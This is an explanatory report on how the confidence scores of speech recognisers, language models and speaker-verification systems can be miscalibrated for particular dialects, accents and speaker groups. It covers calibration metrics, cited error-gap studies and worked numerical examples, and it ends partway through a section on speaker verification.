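# Uneven calibration across dialects, accents and speaker groups

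## What does it mean for a model to be miscalibrated for one group of speakers?

Speech recognisers and language models can give each output a confidence score between 0 and 1, ideally the chance that the output is right. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of all the words that a calibrated recogniser scores at 0.9, about 90% match what the speaker said. Researchers usually check calibration over a whole test set, but confidence that is accurate on average can still be badly off for speakers of one dialect, accent or age group. Research on this problem is scattered, and much of it measures errors but not confidence.

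### Dialect, accent and speaker group

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that is associated with a region or social group, while a dialect differs in grammar and vocabulary. The University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* page makes this distinction, and *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) makes a similar one for speech technology, treating pronunciation as one of several parts of dialect. Models encounter accents through audio, but dialect grammar also appears in writing, so a language model that reads only text can still encounter a dialect's full grammar.

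Everyone has an accent, but Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, found that speech recognition research sometimes treats accent as something only some people have, measured against an unstated default. A dialect is not a faulty version of the standard. The Linguistic Society of America (1997), in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, described the variety now often called African American English (AAE, or AAVE in some sources) as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The resolution also notes that people separate languages from dialects mostly on social and political grounds. For example, Swedes and Norwegians generally understand each other although they speak different "languages", while speakers of some Chinese "dialects" do not understand each other.

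A speaker group is any set of people classed together by dialect, accent, first language, ethnicity, age, gender or speech condition. These groups overlap, and a single label can cover people who speak quite differently. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset whose single "Asian" dialect category includes speakers from both South and East Asia. It also reports that Koenecke and colleagues (2020), who compared error rates for Black and white Americans, found that Black speakers from Rochester were recognised about as well as the white speakers. A group's average error rate or calibration may therefore not hold for every speaker in it.

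### Confidence, overconfidence and ranking

Under the standard definition, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, outputs with confidence p are right with probability p. For example, 80 of 100 predictions at 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower than its accuracy. Both terms describe a collection of outputs. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) instead applies "overconfident" to any single wrong token with a confidence of 0.7 or more. Even a perfectly calibrated recogniser produces some of those, since three in ten of its outputs at 0.7 should be wrong.

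Besides being numerically accurate, confidence scores should rank right outputs above wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so compressing them all into the range between 0.95 and 1 doesn't change it as long as the order stays the same.

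### Where the number comes from

A modern recogniser builds its transcript from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. Confidence is calculated from the probability of the chosen token, but users want a score per word, so the probabilities of a word's tokens have to be combined. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) averages them. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) takes the lowest one, which worked better in that paper's tests. If a word has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.55 and 0.98, its confidence is 0.84 by the average and 0.55 by the minimum.

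The alternative is a separate confidence model. Developers align the recogniser's transcripts with human reference transcripts, label each recognised word right or wrong, and train a second network to predict the label. Jia and Van hamme's network has only a few hundred parameters and uses quantities that the recogniser has already computed, such as a token's score and its rank among the candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues retrained a copy of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to score words instead of producing them. In both cases, the confidence model learns to detect errors from recordings of a particular set of speakers. Jia and Van hamme tested theirs on unfamiliar speech from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection with many accents, but used only the US-accented part.

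When a recogniser drops a word, it gives no confidence score for that error because the word isn't in the transcript. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and had to exclude 7,489 such deletions out of 394,348 aligned word pairs. If recognisers often drop a group's words, those errors will raise the group's word error rate but won't be counted in its calibration.

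For language models, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put the main sources side by side. Token probability works much as it does in speech: on a multiple-choice question, they took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest. For agreement between sampled answers, they posed each question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the commonest answer. Verbalised confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, either a percentage or a hedge such as "probably". Across 23 open models and seven languages, token probability was the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions and stated percentages were the worst. In a smaller check with free-form answers, hedges did somewhat better than token probability. (These are comparisons across whole languages.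 They do not test dialects.)

These measures of confidence can disagree, even when they all come from asking the model. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, and slightly negative between the number and the choice to answer. So a claim that a model is overconfident with some speakers is incomplete unless it specifies which type of confidence the researchers measured and how they obtained it.

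### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping outputs into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the model is calibrated, the points fall along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many outputs are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few words.

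Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number of outputs, acc(b) is the share of outputs in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the bin's mean confidence. For example, if one bin holds 800 words with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 93% are correct, and the other holds 200 words with a mean confidence of 0.60, of which 70% are correct, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036.

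The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence, as *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) does, preserves it, and a positive result means overconfidence. ECE also depends on the number of bins, and on sampling error when bins hold few words. When nearly all outputs are correct, a model with uniformly high confidence gets a low ECE almost automatically, a weakness that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges while still using the measure. Speech recognition on clean recordings is such a case. On audiobook speech, Jia and Van hamme measured an ECE of only 1.67% for raw word scores, although confidence and accuracy differed by almost 18 points in the worst bin.

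### How a pooled check hides a group

Suppose a recogniser produces 1,000 words and gives each one a confidence of 0.9. Speakers from group A said 900 of the words, and 92% of those are right. Speakers from group B said the other 100, and 72% of those are right.

| | Words | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 828 | 92% | 0.90 | −2 points |
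| Group B | 100 | 72 | 72% | 0.90 | +18 points |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, yet someone who trusts the score expects 10 wrong words among B's hundred and gets 28. A has nine times as many words as B, so an underconfidence of 2 points in A cancels an overconfidence of 18 points in B. The smaller the group, the worse its calibration can be while the pooled ECE still looks fine. If B supplied only 20 of the 1,000 words, A would need to be underconfident by less than half a point to cancel the same overconfidence, and nobody would notice that.

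The numbers are invented, but the cancellation happens in real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model with a pooled ECE of 0.073 over 1,065 items, which looks tolerable. But the model was overconfident by 0.22 on one type of question and underconfident by 0.05 on another, which made up 681 of the items. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for subsets like these in twelve language models on four benchmarks. They found them in many combinations of model and benchmark, though in others the model erred in much the same direction throughout. Neither work splits its data by speaker.

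Calibration can also differ between groups when the errors all run in the same direction and so don't cancel out. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) computes overconfidence by ethnicity and education for a model that predicts survey answers, so this example doesn't involve speech either. The model was overconfident for every group, by between 0.017 and 0.116. For white respondents with some college education, its accuracy was 0.548 and its mean confidence 0.582. For Black respondents with the same education, accuracy was lower, at 0.482, but confidence was still 0.560. A model can therefore be more overconfident for the group it serves worse without giving that group higher confidence scores, if accuracy falls more than confidence does.

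Splitting the data once can still hide differences within a group, because B's 18 points could be an average of 0 for some of its speakers and 36 for others. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) raised this problem with calibrating for a few broad groups and proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every one of a large family of possibly overlapping groups.

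This miscalibration matters because people use confidence scores to decide what to check. An editor who looks only at low-scoring words will miss group B's errors, because the model gives those words the same 0.9 it gives everyone else's. A smaller share of errors may then be corrected for the speakers whose transcripts contain the most.

### More errors, worse calibration, worse ranking

Group B in that example has two problems at once, a higher error rate and overconfidence. It has no ranking problem relative to A, because identical scores rank at chance in both groups. It is easy to run these things together, and a study that establishes one of them often gets cited for another. Here is a reference group of 100 words, followed by groups of the same size that are each worse in exactly one respect (all the figures are made up):

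| | Words right | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 80 | 0.98 on 50 words (49 right), 0.62 on 50 (31 right) | 0 | 0.78 |
| More errors only | 20 | 0.38 on 50 words (19 right), 0.02 on 50 (1 right) | 0 | 0.78 |
| Worse calibration only | 80 | 0.99 on 50 words (49 right), 0.95 on 50 (31 right) | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Worse ranking only | 80 | 0.80 on all 100 words | 0 | 0.50 |

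The group with more errors gets very poor transcripts, but the low confidence scores accurately warn the reader. In the group with worse calibration, the scores still rank the words well, so they work for an editor who checks words from the lowest score upwards, but they badly mislead one who treats a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the word is correct. In the group with worse ranking, the average score is accurate but doesn't help an editor find the 20 wrong words.

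The extreme case is a model that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to explain why it reports AUROC alongside ECE. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in practice, on 842 questions that their models got right about 28% of the time. After recalibration, stated confidence clustered near that base rate. Its ECE was better than that of agreement between samples (0.037 against 0.070), but it separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a starker contrast in a model that answers questions about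 images. Two confidence signals had nearly indistinguishable reliability diagrams, but one had an AUROC of 0.49 and the other 0.92.

Speech recognisers with similar error rates can also differ in how well their confidence scores rank correct output above errors. Kuhn and colleagues tested two commercial recognisers, Deepgram and SpeechText.AI, on the same recordings and found word error rates of 12% and 13% but AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.69. The same difference could in principle occur between two groups of speakers on one system, so comparing the groups' error rates is no substitute for measuring how reliable the confidence scores are for each group. A gap in error rates is still a reason to make that measurement, since Kuhn and colleagues read the earlier research as suggesting that confidence scores become less reliable as recognition gets worse.

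## Do speech recognisers know when they have misheard a speaker?

Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Researchers have often documented these gaps but have rarely checked whether confidence scores are low enough to reflect the extra errors.

### Error gaps, then and now

In the best-known comparison, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), and those with white speakers came from a separate project, Voices of California. The average word error rate (WER) across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now outdated, and some of the gap may come from differences between the two projects' recordings.

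*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 26,500 recordings from Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which US English speakers all read the same prompts, so no group had harder sentences than another. The oldest model, Wav2Vec2, has no language model. Whisper's decoder learned from transcripts which wording is likely, and five newer models pass the audio to a large language model that learned from text. The table shows results for six of the nine models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

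| Model | Overall WER (%) | Black speakers' WER (%) | White speakers' WER (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 32.15 | 41.59 (40.87–42.26) | 26.25 (25.47–27.18) | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 11.51 | 18.57 (17.38–20.04) | 10.48 (9.14–11.63) | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.04 | 12.09 (11.35–12.87) | 7.57 (6.18–8.93) | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.79 | 10.25 (9.61–10.81) | 9.42 (8.21–10.64) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
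| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 5.89 | 11.01 (10.69–11.33) | 3.00 (2.78–3.29) | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.73 | 8.45 (8.13–8.70) | 2.79 (2.57–3.05) | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of seven ethnic groups on all nine models. On eight of them, the intervals for Black and white speakers do not overlap. The exception is Whisper-large-v3, but its accuracy still varied across groups, with a WER of only 3.3% for Asian speakers.

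Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model and had the lowest word error rate (WER) for Black speakers, but that rate was still three times its WER for white speakers. The ratio was large because the WER for white speakers was so low; the difference was under 6 percentage points. Wav2Vec2 had a much smaller ratio, but its WER for Black speakers was about 42%. Ginjala and colleagues describe Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's relative gap of 203% as the highest, though in their results the smaller Qwen3 model has a gap of 267%. They recommend reporting both each group's WER and the relative gap, because either can mislead on its own.

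The gap in word error rate between accents may not close by itself as systems improve. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

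That trend test is weak because, with only 16 systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a slow improvement. Comparisons between particular systems are more striking. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS had a word error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper for speakers whose English is influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. Switching to the newer system could have made these speakers' transcripts far worse, even if its results on standard accents looked fine.

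### Why an error gap is not a calibration gap

None of this shows that a recogniser is miscalibrated for anyone, because its confidence may have fallen along with its accuracy. For example, the larger Qwen3 model got roughly 97% of white speakers' words and 91% of Black speakers' words right. Its mean confidence could have been 0.97 and 0.91, or 0.96 for both groups, which would make it overconfident by 5 points for Black speakers. Ginjala et al. and Metzger et al. report errors but not confidence, so their results fit either case.

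A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would take recordings with reference transcripts and speaker labels, then draw a reliability diagram or calculate expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each group. No published study seems to have done this for word confidence by accent, dialect, age or speech impairment, but the literature is scattered, so one could exist.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 400 studies, formalises seven definitions of fairness but also leaves out calibration. The closest definition is equalised odds, which requires a system to accept correct outputs at the same rate in every group, and wrong outputs at the same rate in every group. A recogniser could be calibrated for every group and still fail that test, because a group with more difficult audio can have fewer high scores even among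 its correct words.

### Lower confidence for a badly served group

One large study compares confidence between groups, though it doesn't measure calibration. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied recordings from an Amazon voice assistant. They had no demographic data on individual speakers, so they used US census data to find ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one demographic category. They compared mean confidence across these categories and picked the one with the largest drop, without naming it. That category covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes and about 1% of 4.5 million hours of audio.

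This cohort's mean confidence was a relative 11.7% below the overall average. On a smaller set of transcribed recordings, split by the same ZIP codes, the cohort's word error rate (WER) was a relative 41.7% higher than everyone else's. The two groups made a similar mix of requests, so different uses of the assistant probably don't explain the gap. A newer recogniser had a larger WER gap, 56.3%.

So confidence did fall where errors rose, which is some evidence against the worst case, in which a recogniser is equally sure of everyone. But Dheram and colleagues chose the cohort for its low confidence, so it was never going to be an example of confidence staying high. Their figures also don't show whether confidence fell by the right amount, because they give no absolute error rates:

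- If other speakers' WER was 10%, the cohort's was about 14%. Word accuracy then fell from 90% to 86%, a relative drop of under 5%, and confidence fell by more than it should have.
- If other speakers' WER was 30%, the cohort's was about 43%. Accuracy then fell from 70% to 57%, a relative drop of 18%, and confidence fell by too little.

Even this comparison is rough, because Dheram and colleagues define confidence as the chance that every word in an output is correct, while WER counts errors in individual words.

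People also found the cohort's speech harder to transcribe. Three people transcribed each recording independently. All three agreed on 40.5% of the cohort's recordings, against 51.0% for other speakers, and all three disagreed on 26.2%, against 16.9%. When all three disagreed, a fourth person settled the transcript. Dheram and colleagues suggest that the transcribers may have been unfamiliar with the cohort's speech, just as the recogniser had little of it in its training data.

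Transcribers' mistakes can distort measurements of calibration. If a transcriber mishears a word that the recogniser confidently got right, the word is counted as a confident error. The recogniser could therefore appear more overconfident than it is for groups whose speech is unfamiliar to transcribers. It can also appear less overconfident than it is, because an error goes uncounted when the transcriber makes the same one.

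Dheram and colleagues used confidence to find badly served speakers because it needs no transcripts, so they could apply it to millions of hours of audio. They also tried this without ZIP codes, by turning each speaker's wake word (the word that activates the assistant) into a numerical summary of the voice, sorting the summaries into 50 clusters, and picking the 10% of clusters with the lowest mean confidence. On a different set of recordings, speakers in those clusters had a WER 65% higher than everyone else's.

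But searching for low confidence is a reliable way to find poorly served groups only if confidence is about equally well calibrated for every group. If the recogniser gets 80% of words right for two groups, but its mean confidence is 0.80 for one and 0.94 for the other, the search would find only the first, though both need the same help. When confidence falls, but by less than accuracy does, the search will find the group and understate the recogniser's error rate for it. One way to check for missed groups would be to transcribe a random sample from the high-confidence clusters.

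### How a recogniser becomes sure of a wrong word

There is good reason to expect some overconfidence with unfamiliar speech. Softmax divides all the probability among the tokens in the vocabulary, usually with no option for "this sound is unlike anything in training". If a recogniser hears an unfamiliar pronunciation and gives the wrong word a score of 6, the right word 2, and all other words far lower scores, the wrong word gets a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e²), or about 0.98. The probability depends on the difference between the scores, so it may be high even when neither word matches the sound well.

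This could happen with African American English (AAE), whose speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, note that the shortened form differs by a single sound from 21 other words, including "guess". They studied this feature, and the pronunciation of "-ing" as "-in", in CORAAL interviews with 68 speakers from Washington, DC. Shortened pronunciations had a small but significant effect on WER, raising it by an estimated 0.02 to 0.04. That is far too little to explain the error gaps between groups, and the study did not measure confidence.

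Wording can have a similar effect. A recogniser combines evidence from the sound with estimates of which words usually follow each other, learned from text that is mostly in standard English. In AAE, "he be working" can mean that he usually works. Suppose the audio favours "he be" over "he'll be" by 3 to 2, but "he'll be" is 20 times as common in the training data. Combining the two gives odds of about 13 to 1 for "he'll be", so the recogniser writes the standard phrase with a confidence of 0.93.

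That score could be well calibrated for speakers who resemble the training data. But if a group of speakers uses the two phrases equally often, "he'll be" is right only 40% of the time for audio like this, so the recogniser is overconfident by 53 points. These numbers are invented, but the error arises because the score depends on how often speakers in the training data use each phrase.

A language model can also reduce errors on dialect speech if it has been trained on the dialect. When Mojarad and Tang added one to Wav2Vec2, errors on the words they were studying fell from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of these errors in which the recogniser substituted a similar-sounding word fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. However, they had trained the language model on CORAAL transcripts from the same city, including those of the interviews they tested. A model trained mostly on standard text might help much less.

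How likely a sentence is as text is a poor guide to whether the recogniser heard it correctly. Liu and Lee (2021), in *Utterance-level neural confidence measure for end-to-end children speech recognition*, tested this on Mandarin-speaking children by training small networks to predict whether a whole transcript was correct, each from a different score inside the recogniser. AUROC was 0.84 and 0.85 for the two scores that reflected the audio, but only 0.66 and 0.58 for the two language-model scores. The weighted total that the recogniser uses to choose its transcript reached 0.78, so adding the language-model scores gave a worse guide than either audio score alone.

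### What noise can and cannot tell us

The clearest measurements of confident errors come from tests with background noise. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo and colleagues tested a medium-sized Whisper model on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. The noise had the rhythm and frequency profile of speech but contained no words. At the loudest noise levels, 10 to 20% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.041 when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise to 0.086 when the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech.

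Whisper's errors rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but its ECE stayed fairly steady until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. Between those points, its confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy. In louder noise, its confidence fell less than its accuracy. Confidence could likewise track accuracy for a group of speakers with a moderate error gap but not for a group with a very large one, though nobody has shown that accents work this way.

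Noise and accents affect speech recognition differently. Noise hides information in the speech, so the recogniser has weak evidence for every word. An accent changes sounds in regular ways, and listeners who know it have no trouble. A recogniser that hasn't learned those regularities may get clear evidence for the wrong word, and could then be more overconfident than it is in noise. Or it may have been trained on plenty of speech in that accent and be well calibrated. The noise results show that a modern recogniser can be confidently wrong, but they don't show which speakers this affects.

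### Text that nobody said

Sometimes a recogniser writes whole phrases that nobody said. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that Whisper's decoder is essentially a language model guided by audio. When the audio provides little evidence, the decoder continues with likely text, because it was trained to produce fluent sentences and rarely to produce nothing. When Zolkepli ran a large version of Whisper on 42 clips of background noise without speech, it wrote words for 61.9% of them.

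Whisper invents text more often for some speakers than for others. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), as summarised by Zolkepli, tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. Aphasia is a language impairment that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims of authority. Inventions were more common for people with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

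The number of words a recogniser adds can also depend on accent. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 added 9.6 words per 100 on Indian-accented recordings but only about 1 per 100 on US-accented ones. About 43% of the added words were in loops of repeated text and 48% were function words such as "the". The rest changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A few runaway transcripts probably account for much of the added text on Indian-accented recordings, since the 95% interval for the word error rate there runs from 9% to 44%. The medium-sized version of Whisper added only 1.5 words per 100 on the same recordings, so the accent alone doesn't explain the result.

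These studies count invented words but do not report what probability Whisper assigned to them. Some inventions evidently get low probabilities, because Huo and colleagues filtered out obvious ones partly by their low average probability. But Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, lacks the settings that Whisper's own code uses to reject such output. A hospital or court that runs Whisper through vLLM could therefore receive an invented sentence without the signals that might have exposed it.

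### Children and people with impaired speech

Part of Liu and Lee's work on children comes closest to testing confidence by speaker group. They used one recogniser trained on children's speech and another trained only on adults, and they report overconfidence when the adult recogniser transcribed children. But they had built the confidence network for the children's recogniser, so the overconfidence may come from moving the network to a different recogniser rather than from the children's voices. The result also does not include an ECE for each group.

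*Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023) compares confidence scores for individual speech sounds between native and non-native children. Most averages were similar in the two groups. The vowel "aw" averaged 88 out of 100 for non-native children and 95 for native children, while "g" averaged 45 for non-native children and 34 for native children. These scores are for judging pronunciation and don't show how often the recogniser was right about a word, so similar averages could mean good or bad calibration.

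In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid confidence scores, arguing that they may be unreliable when speech is noisy or ambiguous, though they don't test this. They accept a transcript only if two versions of Whisper produce the same text and that text passes a further check. When a child is reading aloud, the text must match the sentence on the page. In conversation, GPT-5 must not flag anything odd in it. On Dutch and English recordings, this method accepted between 21% and 56% of utterances, and at most 2.6% of those contained an error.

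That error rate is impressive, but the check on conversation also favours standard wording. Lathouwers and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot identify a correct transcript of an ungrammatical sentence. A language model that assigns low probability to dialect grammar could likewise reject correct transcripts of dialect speakers, so people would have to check more of those speakers' transcripts by hand.

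Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that confidence scores can still be useful for impaired speech. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, they trained a language model to correct a recogniser's transcripts. On recordings of people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, the corrections nearly doubled the word error rate, from 10.8% to 20.0%, because the model changed words that were already right. A version that also received each word's confidence score kept the error rate at 10.6%, evidently because the scores helped it leave correct words alone.

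Their figures also provide weak evidence of uneven calibration. For those recordings, mean confidence was 0.954 among the less confident utterances and 0.989 among the more confident ones. For a set of commands and spontaneous speech from people with Parkinson's disease, the corresponding means were lower, at 0.926 and 0.976, even though the recogniser made slightly fewer errors, with a WER of 9.9%. The evidence is weak because the difference in WER is small and the scores measure how concentrated the recogniser's probabilities are, not its chance of being right. Hernandez and colleagues also warn that the scores may not be well calibrated across conditions.

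### What vendors promise

Customers of commercial recognisers mostly have to rely on the documentation. Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* describes its score as "a calibrated probability", and says that about 93% of words with a score of 0.93 are correct. Under limitations, it says that the model can be "confidently wrong" on heavy accents that are rare in the training data. Both statements can be true if the 93% is an average over many speakers. But the page gives no figures for any accent or group, so customers can't tell which speakers might have a lower percentage, or how much lower it might be.

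AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* promises less. It explains that word scores combine probabilities from the acoustic model and the language model, and that the score for a transcript is the average over its words. It doesn't claim that the scores are calibrated, and it gives no breakdown by speaker group either. (Other vendors may publish more.)

Deepgram's advice on finding transcript errors shows why the missing figures matter. The company suggests estimating the number of errors as (1 − mean confidence) × the number of words, then flagging that many words, starting with the lowest scores. For 1,000 words with a mean confidence of 0.95, that means flagging 50, which works well if about 50 words are wrong. But if the recogniser gets 200 words wrong for a speaker with another accent, at the same mean confidence, at least 150 errors will go unflagged,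 however well the scores rank the words.

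## Why can a voice system rank speakers well and still be miscalibrated for some accents?

No one has measured word confidence by accent, but researchers have measured calibration by accent in speaker verification, a related task that involves deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, whatever the words. The main study, *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents in English* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022), found that systems could tell people apart about equally well in every accent, but far too readily matched two different people who both had Indian accents.

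### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, describe the usual steps:

1. The system turns each recording into a series of acoustic measurements, typically one set every 10 milliseconds.
2. A neural network, trained to tell thousands of speakers apart, condenses each series into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice.
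3. A second model, called the backend, compares the two embeddings and gives the pair a score, which is higher for more similar voices.
4. A calibration step multiplies the score by one constant and adds another, which turns it into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting two recordings if one person made both, divided by the probability of getting them if two different people did. A ratio of 19 means the recordings are 19 times more likely if one person made both, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. A log ratio of 0 is no evidence either way, and a negative one favours different speakers.

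Converting a likelihood ratio into a confidence between 0 and 1 requires knowing how common matches are. If 5% of pairs match, the odds of a match before anyone listens are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 19 gives even odds, or a confidence of 0.5. The same ratio would give a much higher confidence at a bank where most callers are who they say they are.

A bank compares the caller's voice with a recording from the customer's enrollment, and has to accept or reject the call. A false acceptance lets an impostor in, while a false rejection locks the customer out, which the survey by Lin and colleagues describes as a risk for people whose voices have changed with age or illness. In forensic comparison, an examiner compares a recording of the offender with one of the suspect, and can report the likelihood ratio itself as evidence. Both uses need an accurate likelihood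 ratio. A police search through a large archive may only need the matches in the right order, if people will listen to the top ones.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) defines a likelihood ratio as calibrated if it equals the rate at which the system produces that value for same-speaker pairs divided by the rate for different-speaker pairs. For example, a ratio of 19 should occur 19 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs.

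### Cllr and the threshold

The usual measure of quality is Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost. With x for the log ratio of a pair, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^(−x)) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + e^x) over different-speaker pairs]

A different-speaker pair contributes 0.02 at a log ratio of −4.5, 1 at 0 and 4.4 at 3, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. Lower values are better, and a system that gave every pair a log ratio of 0 would have a Cllr of 1.

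Cllr measures both calibration errors and ranking errors. To separate the two, researchers find the transformation of the scores that keeps their order and gives the lowest Cllr on the test data. This minimum Cllr measures the loss from imperfect ranking, and the actual Cllr minus the minimum is the calibration loss.

In *AMECxSV* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of speakers recorded in several languages, the raw similarity scores had a Cllr of 0.90, hardly better than no information. But the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was only 3.6%. Calibrating all the scores with the same two constants cut Cllr to 0.14 and left the equal error rate unchanged.

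Calibrated ratios also settle where to put the threshold. Accepting a pair is worthwhile when the expected cost of a false acceptance is below that of a false rejection. If P is the share of pairs that match, that means accepting when

likelihood ratio > (cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection) × (1 − P) / P

Estevez and Ferrer gave false rejections a weight of 0.05 and false acceptances a weight of 0.95, which is equivalent to treating both errors as equally bad when P is 0.05. The threshold is then 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 2.94 as a natural log. It would be the same if half the pairs matched and a false acceptance were 19 times as bad as a false rejection. They weighted their version of Cllr the same way, so it mostly reflects different-speaker pairs.

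*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) points out that the error rate can reach 100% if the likelihood ratios are miscalibrated.

### What a shift of 2 does

Suppose a system is calibrated for most speakers, and its log ratios for different-speaker pairs follow a bell curve. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer prove that the curve's variance must then be twice the distance from its mean to zero, and that the log ratios for same-speaker pairs must follow its mirror image around zero. If the standard deviation is 3, the variance is 9, so the means are −4.5 for different-speaker pairs and +4.5 for same-speaker pairs. Now suppose every log ratio for one accent is 2 too high.

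| | Most speakers | Shifted accent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log ratio, different speakers | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Mean log ratio, same speaker | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Different-speaker pairs above 2.94 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Same-speaker pairs below 2.94 | 30% | 12% |
| AUROC within the accent | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| True value of a reported ratio of 19 | 19 | 2.6 |

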